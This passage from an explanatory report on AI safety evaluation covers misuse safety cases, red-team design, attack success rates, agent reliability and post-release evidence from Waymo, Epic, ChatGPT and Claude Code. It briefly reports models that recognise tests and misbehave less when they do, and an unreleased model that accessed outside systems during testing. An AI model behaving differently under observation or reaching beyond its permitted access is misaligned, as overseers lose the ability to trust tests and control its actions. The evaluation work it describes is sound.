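The estimate depends heavily on the testers being at least as good as the attackers. Suppose real novices could get past the safeguards in half the time. Each answer would take 1.25 days, so a persistent novice would get 96 answers, the equivalent of 48 days with the unprotected assistant. If the chance of success without safeguards rises steadily between 30 and 120 days, the novice would have a 3.6% chance of success. The assistant would then add £2.6 million a year, and the company should not release it.

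Safeguards can also get weaker after release, because many more people look for ways around them and may publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing, and require the company to fix a growing problem or restrict access within a month. In one simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a method that defeated all the safeguards became public. A month is soon enough in that simulation because novices work slowly, but it would be far too long for a harm that someone could carry out in two days, a case the paper leaves to future work.

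Clymer and colleagues' model assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. It keeps the number of attempts and the damage per success fixed, although a helpful assistant might tempt people who would never otherwise have tried, or help them do more damage. It also assumes that attempts are independent, although one successful attacker could teach others. Clymer and colleagues accept that some assumptions are false and suggest making them all conservative, meaning likely to overstate the risk. But if every choice is very cautious, the result may raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

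Several important claims rest on expert judgement. Experts decide whether the harmful requests are representative, supply many of the numbers, and judge that the assistant couldn't add unacceptable risk by any other route. This last judgement is especially difficult to make about a general-purpose model. If experts overlook a route to harm, testing the safeguards on the known route won't reveal it.

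Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is probably more useful for finding the assumptions that could reverse a decision than for predicting the annual damage. In the example above, a company that saw it was close to its limit could hire better testers before arguing about the value of D.

### Deciding what to measure

Many pre-release tests are fairly simple. A benchmark, for example, is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically. In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance on using benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

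Starting with an objective means stating the decision that a measurement will inform and the quality it should measure. "Test the assistant's medical knowledge" states neither. A better objective is to decide whether the assistant can answer questions about storing medicines without a pharmacist's help, by measuring how often its advice would spoil a medicine. Even an excellent score on a medical exam would be of little use for that decision.

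Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. International guidance from July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026) still refers readers to the draft for testing agents. The guidance covers automated evaluations but excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it will still have to work out what a score means for a release.

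NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes another draft, AI 200-2, which helps organisations build an evaluation for their own system. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. The pharmacy could apply them to refunds:

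| Stage | What the pharmacy might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that the evaluation will settle whether the assistant can issue refunds without staff approval |
| Define and construct | Choose to measure wrong refunds and wrong refusals, and create 500 test orders, including split deliveries and damaged parcels |
| Apply and measure | Run every order several times, with customers explaining the problem in different ways |
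| Synthesise and interrogate | Compare the errors with those of staff, and list the situations that the test left out |

Marks, a risk consultant, worries that organisations will turn the framework into another checklist. Before relying on an evaluation, he would want to know what it didn't test. The pharmacy could usefully ask its model supplier the same question, because the supplier's high scores may come from tasks unlike the pharmacy's. AI 200-2 is a draft, and NIST asked for comments on it by 6 October 2026.

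### From the questions tested to similar questions

NIST has finished a more technical report, AI 800-3, which separates two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the test questions, and generalised accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers 368 of 400 test questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%, because there is no uncertainty about how it does on those 400 questions. If they are a random sample of the questions customers ask, the uncertainty about its generalised accuracy is:

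0.92 ± 1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400), or about 89% to 95%

To narrow this range, the pharmacy needs to test the assistant on more questions. Repeating the same questions won't help, because the assistant gives the same answers each time. If its answers varied, asking each question several times would also help.

The difference between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can affect which model a company buys. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but the results couldn't establish that it would be better on similar questions.

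NIST also used a statistical model to separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one with questions about tables of data and the other with logical arguments to judge. They were more consistent on repeated attempts at the same table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. The method needs extra assumptions about the data, but it can reveal patterns that the average alone doesn't show.

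This arithmetic doesn't help if the sample comes from the wrong population. If pharmacists wrote the 400 questions, the range of 89% to 95% would apply only to pharmacists' questions, and customers may word theirs very differently.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that the choice of tasks and scoring often undermined researchers' conclusions. For example, a benchmark of "safe medical advice" might consist of multiple-choice exam questions. A high score would be evidence of medical knowledge, but it wouldn't establish that the model gives customers safe advice, because they don't supply possible answers and sometimes leave out the most important fact.

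Tests of safeguards can have the same problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules. Some models had answered between 31% and 52% of them even though nobody had tried to get around their safeguards. But not all the requests were clearly harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

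A model that refused all ten would get a perfect safety score on that category, although some of its refusals would be mistakes. Developers who trained for the score could make their models less useful without making them safer.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that testers achieve. Researchers calculate it in different ways, so the rates for two safeguards may not be comparable.

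The number of tries makes an enormous difference. If each try has a probability p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, the researchers picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request. For the older method, they judged a single answer. Extra tries alone can raise the success rate, since an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to one between two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

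The number of tries a test should allow depends on the use. A single try may be reasonable for a service that quickly suspends suspicious accounts. For a model that anyone can download, thousands of tries are more realistic, because nobody can stop the user from repeating a request.

Success rates also depend on the judge, usually another model, that decides whether each attack worked. If the judge recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly counts a share w of failures as successes, then on average:

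measured rate = s × true rate + w × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems against which attacks succeed half the time. The judge is right in 80% of cases on both, yet it reports average success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This could happen if it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. The second system looks much worse only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. In an earlier study, judges often mistook one Claude model's way of answering safely for a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models.

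If people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system, they can estimate s and w and correct the result:

true rate = (measured rate − w) / (s − w)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction works only if the people checking agree on what counts as harmful, and Chouldechova and colleagues report that studies rarely define this clearly.

These objections apply to comparisons. A single verified success still disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, no matter who achieved it or how many tries it took.

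### Why an accurate agent can be unreliable

An AI agent can move money or delete records by mistake. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should test an agent's reliability as well as its accuracy. It divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how serious the failures are.

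Two versions of the pharmacy's assistant could each process 80% of refunds correctly. If one always fails when an order arrived in two parcels, the pharmacy can send those orders to staff. If the other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any order, no simple rule will identify the orders it will get wrong, and its chance of handling the same order correctly five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

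The Princeton researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction.

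Most agents also couldn't tell which tasks they would complete and which they would get wrong. The pharmacy should therefore be wary of letting the assistant decide when to involve a person. A fixed rule, such as handing every question about pregnancy to a person, doesn't depend on the assistant's ability to predict its own errors.

In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The researchers found this by using a language model to check full records of the agents' work against a list of rules, and they could not have found it from the final scores alone. This is a good reason for the pharmacy to keep the £50 limit in the order system even if the assistant does very well in testing.

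The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and developers have since released newer models. Faults in the tests also distorted some results. When the answer key was wrong, a confident agent that answered correctly looked overconfident. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent after the researchers removed tasks with known errors.

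One paper suggests that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for working alone. That seems sensible only if the person can catch enough of the agent's errors, which a pharmacy using the agent would have to test separately.

### Designing an informative red-team exercise

A red team's failure to break a system is only as informative as the test was demanding. In NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends several conditions that make such a failure more informative.

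Testers need a clear goal. If they are told only to "try to break the assistant", they can't tell when they have succeeded. The pharmacy could instead ask them to obtain the delivery address from a test account that isn't theirs, and decide in advance how to measure success. If the real goal is too dangerous to attempt, testers should be given a substitute that is at least as easy as the real one. Otherwise, they might fail at the substitute while an attacker could still achieve the real goal.

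**Matched resources.** The developer should compare the testers' skill, time and money with those of the attackers in its threat profile. If an attacker could spend three months and the testers have two weeks, the developer can compensate by giving the testers extra access or dividing the task into parts. The testers should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would.

The product around a model affects which attacks work. A bank's login system can block an attack that works on the model alone, and a badly connected tool can introduce new ones. The Institute suggests testing the model without safeguards, then with them, and then inside the finished product. Comparing the results helps identify which part provides the protection.

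Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers a wage plus a bonus for defeating the safeguards, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company. An employee who will profit from the release has a reason to give up early. The Institute adds that developers should consider waiving testers' legal liability, since they may hold back if a successful attack could get them sued.

Even if the incentives are good, the company must decide whether to tell testers the right answers in advance. A real novice often can't tell whether an answer is right and may lose weeks acting on a wrong one. Giving testers the answers makes their task easier, so the test probably overstates the risk. Withholding the answers and penalising mistakes is more realistic, but testers who return month after month will eventually learn the answers anyway. Clymer and colleagues compromise by withholding the answers but letting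 testers submit guesses without a penalty.

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had reported a large rise in the expert effort needed to defeat some companies' safeguards against biological misuse. The improvement was uneven across companies and kinds of misuse, and the Institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they had tested. The rise is encouraging, but a developer still has to compare the effort needed with the effort an attacker would be willing to make. Safeguards that take ten hours to defeat instead of ten minutes are 60 times better by this measure, but they would still not deter someone prepared to work for a month.

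### When the test differs from real use

A test before release may understate how often a model will misbehave in use. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and that this awareness could make them misbehave less.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it takes a conversation for a test, and misbehaves in 5% of other conversations. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 4.5% of all real conversations. Adding more tests of the same kind would help the developer estimate the 1% rate more precisely, but that rate would still understate misbehaviour in real use.

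The safety case for misuse safeguards also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues defended this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake safe behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. A developer using their argument today would need fresh evidence for each new model. The developer could build tests from real tasks, with private details removed, and compare the results with monitored use after release. Controls outside the model are less affected by this problem, because the pharmacy's order system will refuse a £60 refund even if the model behaves differently in use than it did in tests.

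Differences in procedure between testing and real use can matter too. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the company fixes new weaknesses every 24 hours. A real attacker who finds one can use only a few answers that day, but a tester with a list of requests could get them all answered before the fix. So during testing, the company also applies a fix as soon as a tester has had three requests answered. This makes the test a fairer measure of the safeguards, but only if experts are right that a novice couldn't benefit from more than three answers a day.

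Companies may also release a combination of parts that nobody has tested together. With three versions of a model, one of two filters, and four tools that can each be on or off, there are 3 × 2 × 2⁴, or 96, combinations. Testing each part alone would not reveal that a filter reads customers' messages but not the documents a new tool brings in. The pharmacy doesn't have to test all 96 combinations, but it should test the one it plans to release.

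### Who should write the case, and when?

A safety case made at release may come too late for the most capable models, which can do damage during training or testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing.

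A company could require a safety case before a training run like this begins or continues. The use case would then be the training itself, and the people at risk would include anyone whose computers the model could reach. Since nobody knows exactly what the finished model will be able to do, the safety case would have to rely mainly on containment, such as limits on network access, and on a commitment to stop if tests during training find an unexpected ability. The company would need to revise the safety case at each test, because the model would soon be more capable than the one described at the start.

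Developers who write their own cases have a conflict of interest. The company chooses the acceptable level of risk, the experts and the testers, then judges whether its own argument is convincing, and it usually earns money only if it decides that it is. Honest staff can also go wrong, because people arguing that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues exclude testers who own shares in the company, but the same conflict can affect the experts who estimate the number of attackers.

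Handing the whole job to outsiders would also have a drawback, because writing the case may force the developer's engineers to confront gaps in their own reasoning. It is probably better for the developer to write the case, for independent reviewers to try to refute it, and for someone other than the product's manager to decide whether to proceed. The reviewers would need access to the system as well as the document. For example, reviewers of the pharmacy's case would have to question the assistant themselves to discover that it confuses two medicines with similar names.

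## What is observed once systems are in use

After release, a developer can check its safety case against what happens to real people, including those its testers did not anticipate. This evidence is more realistic than a test but harder to interpret, because there is often no comparison group and the company whose product is in question may hold the records.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

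Many US health systems use software to choose which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, one such product covers 70 million patients a year. It was meant to find people who were going to get sick, but its developers trained it to predict how much their care would cost. Cost is a convenient proxy because insurers already record it as a single number, and sicker people's care tends to cost more.

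*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients who had the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, which means the score did not accurately measure need. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because of unequal access to care, so the software gave Black patients lower scores.

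Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every two months, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, so she sees a doctor only once a year, and her care costs $3,000. The software correctly predicts that the second woman's care will cost less next year, then ranks her lower for help she needs just as much.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally ill patients had an equal chance of extra help, the share of Black patients among those receiving it would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate came from a calculation, and no health system had tried the change. Retraining the software to predict illness might not close the whole gap, because patients who rarely see a doctor also have fewer diagnoses on record.

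The software predicted costs well, so the researchers found the problem only by using a separate measure of health and comparing groups. Similarly, if the pharmacy judges its assistant by the number of complaints, it could also phone a random sample of customers a week later and ask what they took. It could then compare the results for customers who write fluent English with those for customers who don't.

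### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, which supplies many US hospitals with patient-record software, provides a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. The first version calculated a risk score from information such as age, laboratory results and medicines.

In 2021, researchers outside the company published a validation of that version on patients admitted to hospital. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a sensitivity of 33% at standard alert settings, which means the model would flag 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and miss 67. Only 12% of its flags were right. Staff would therefore have to respond to about 275 flags to find those 33 patients, and 242 of the flags would be false.

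Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Tuning can help a hospital balance missed cases against false alarms, but it cannot make a weak model good at avoiding both. Epic's reply implies that each hospital has to test the model on its own patients first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this testing.

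That study tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is good, but they varied between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

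The same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* analysed the second version in two ways:

| What counts as one case | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| A whole hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| A single prediction | 0.62 | About 4% |

The model updates its score throughout a stay. Hourly scoring over four days would produce 96 scores, but an analysis by stay would reduce them to one result. The analysis by prediction is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses have to deal with alerts as they arrive. In that analysis there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, although it may count several alerts about one patient as separate mistakes. A hospital could reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for a few hours.

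These studies measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether its alerts help patients. An alert about someone whom doctors are already treating can count as correct without changing anything. To find out whether the alerts save lives, hospitals would need to compare similar patients with and without the alerts.

### Waymo's crash rates on city streets

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, can make a much clearer claim about outcomes. In September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by the end of June. They were in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

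Its detailed rates to the end of March 2026, from Waymo's safety page, cover 220.6 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that it must send to the federal road safety agency, whoever was at fault. For the human benchmark, its researchers start with police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They then give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in its suburbs. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25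 × 2, or 5 crashes per million miles. If people do only a quarter of their driving there, the ordinary city average would be 3, and using it would make Waymo look worse than it is.

The researchers also raise the injury crash benchmark for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. If they do this by dividing by 0.68, the benchmark without the correction would be about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be large, at about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo also finds a large difference in airbag crashes, for which it makes no such correction.

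The size of the reduction in injury crashes depends as much on a city's human drivers as on Waymo. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.70 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 7.25 for human drivers, a reduction of 90%. In Los Angeles its rate was only slightly higher, at 0.91, but the reduction was 62% because the benchmark was 2.42. The reduction also varied by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 13 injury crashes where the benchmark predicted 340. The reduction was smaller for crashes in which one vehicle hit the back of another, with 73 where the benchmark predicted 139, because a careful car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

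### Independent checks and criticism of Waymo's figures

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body for US car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers. Companies must report even a light touch between cars, so IIHS researchers counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, were in 64 of these over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

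The results again varied between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's own figure of 90%, but Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes and includes more recent driving. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes across the four cities, close to Waymo's overall figure.

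Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. The critics argue that much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking, which an ordinary new car can also have. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on today's roads. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but someone choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a sober friend in a new car would need a comparison with sober drivers in new cars.

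Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined statistics can be used as publicity and to play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae also notes that Waymo reported 797 crashes to the federal government in six months. That number includes any physical contact, and in 41% of the collisions that Waymo analysed for severity, the vehicles' speed changed by less than one mile per hour. But Koopman's point about other incidents is harder to dismiss, because the benchmark comparison leaves out crashes in which a Waymo car touched nothing, even if it may have contributed, and would leave out a robotaxi that blocked a fire engine for ten minutes. The journalist Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

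Waymo also acknowledges that its benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night, and that the figures cover too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The 95% reduction in serious crashes also rests on few events, since 55 fewer crashes implies about three where the benchmark predicted 58. Even if the benchmark were exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% because of chance alone.

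### What narrow operating conditions make possible

Waymo can state a crash rate because its use case is specific. It knows how many miles its cars have driven, and on which roads. Humans drive on the same roads, and police records show how often they injure someone. If Waymo's cars drove anywhere in the world, its researchers would struggle to find a fair benchmark, even with perfect records of the cars' crashes.

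The narrow conditions also exclude some hazards. The cities in the comparison have no significant snowfall, for example, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that the cars use only roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo therefore can't use these results to claim that its cars are safe on a snowy mountain pass. If it expands to one, it will need new evidence, just as the hospital did when it bought a new X-ray scanner. Combining the results can hide a bad record over the first 100,000 miles in a new environment, because they would be a tiny share of a total that includes 270 million old miles. A company entering a new environment should report its results there separately until it has enough data.

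IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not have to publish their driverless mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, says the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A regulator that wants to check claims like Waymo's therefore needs to require companies to report miles as well as crashes.

The developer of a general-purpose model has no standard unit of use, such as the mile for cars, and no person does the model's whole job for comparison. For part of its assistant's work, the pharmacy can count questions and compare the assistant's answers with those of pharmacists. It could take 2,000 real questions about combining medicines, have pharmacists answer a random half and the assistant answer the rest, and have independent experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. The results would support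 a claim about medicine questions at that pharmacy, which is more useful to its customers than a general claim about the model.

### What people bring to ChatGPT

OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general assistant, so few uses are clearly unintended. Its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT found that most messages had nothing to do with paid work. Practical advice, looking things up and help with writing were among the most common uses. Categories this broad are of limited help in finding hazards, since a request for "practical advice" could be about a bicycle or a drug overdose.

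In October 2025 the company published estimates of much rarer conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users active in a given week, and of all messages, that showed possible signs of distress:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, any suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
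| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two rows into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because OpenAI didn't compare users with similar people who didn't use it.

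Estimates of rare events are very sensitive to classification errors. Suppose 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The estimated rate would be 0.07%, more than three times the true figure. A system that missed many cases could produce an estimate that is too low. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

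### How OpenAI changed its training and tests

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in these conversations, had clinicians review them, and used them to train and test its models. It taught the default model to recognise distress, avoid endorsing delusions and direct people to professional help. Outside the model, it expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that spend longer reasoning.

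OpenAI also expanded its standard pre-release tests, which had covered suicide and self-harm, to include other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. Observing real use had in effect extended the use case, because OpenAI could no longer treat these conversations as outside its responsibility.

| Subject of difficult test conversations | Good responses, earlier GPT-5 (automated grading) | Good responses, updated GPT-5 (automated grading) | Fall in bad responses from GPT-4o to updated GPT-5 (clinicians' grading) |
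|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated tests showed the most improvement on psychosis and mania, where clinicians saw the least. Both results can be true because the two methods compared the new model with different older ones, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the automated scores alone. Clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test conversations, so the share of bad responses in the tests is not the share in ordinary use.

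OpenAI estimates that, in real conversations, ChatGPT responses that didn't meet the company's own guides fell by 65% for the first two subjects and by about 80% for emotional reliance. These estimates don't show how many people sought help or felt better afterwards.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the situations in which the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI later built tests from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong and estimated that its latest models remained reliable in over 95% of them. The pharmacy could easily miss the same weakness if each of its test conversations contained only one question. It should also plan for distressed customers. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a pharmacy with 20,000 chat users a week would see about 30 people with signs of suicidal planning, and perhaps more, since people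 visit a pharmacy's website for different reasons than they open ChatGPT.

### Misuse that companies and journalists detect

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. The reports confirm that some of the misuse developers feared does happen. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used the company's coding agent to carry out much of an espionage campaign. Simpler misuse seems to be more common. Google DeepMind researchers classified publicly reported incidents in 2024 and found that most, such as impersonating somebody with a faked voice or picture, needed little technical skill.

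Neither kind of source can show how common each type of misuse is. Journalists are more likely to notice a fake video of a politician than a private message that tricks one pensioner. A company sees more of what happens on its own service, but it can report only what it detects. Suppose it catches 60% of people who send mass phishing emails and 5% of careful spies. If it bans 600 phishers and five spies, phishers will appear to outnumber spies by 120 to 1 in its report. The real numbers would be 1,000 and 100, a ratio of 10 to 1.

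A misuse that never appears in reports may still have happened. A lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has sent a million scam messages, because victims of such conspicuous misuse complain. It is weak evidence that nobody has misused the system by asking a few innocent-looking questions over several months. A developer that wants to relax a safeguard because nobody has been caught should first estimate how likely it would have been to catch them. The safeguard itself may also have deterred people.

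Companies can make the opposite mistake and count harmless activity as misuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model, Claude, to rate the risk of nearly a million actions by its customers' AI agents. Among the published examples, the group of actions with the highest risk involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes many apparent data thefts were safety tests, but it has limited means of checking because it can't see the customer's whole system.

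The pharmacy can get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of approved refunds. Suppose its fraud team blocks 100 false claims in a month in which the assistant approves 20,000 refunds. Staff check 500 of those refunds with the courier and find that ten (2%) were fraudulent. That suggests about 400 undetected frauds, so the pharmacy is catching only about one in five. Model developers can also sample ordinary conversations, though they have to protect users' privacy and may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a user is lying.

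### How people oversee coding agents

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for writing software. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among those with about 750. At the same time, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

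Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the reasons for interruptions only partly support it. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those are sensible reasons to interrupt, but they don't show that users would notice a dangerous command. The experienced group also consists of people who liked the product enough to keep using it, so individual users may have changed less than the averages suggest.

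In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests in Claude Code by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were willing to disagree with it. People may think about a plan but approve a routine command with little thought after dozens of similar requests.

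A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To test this, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
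|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The reviewers caught only 5% of what the check missed, so they would have been a poor second layer despite being a different kind of control. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk.

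Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic was promoting the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, which is sensible if they have few enough to review carefully.

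This evidence supports asking people about fewer, larger decisions. The pharmacy might let the assistant look up orders without approval, but have an employee review each proposed change to its refund rules. But Anthropic's users mostly write software, so the pharmacy would still have to measure how its own staff behave.

### Endoscopists after regular use of AI

Working with AI may also affect how well people work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

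After introducing the software, the centres used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without it, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less attentive when it was off.

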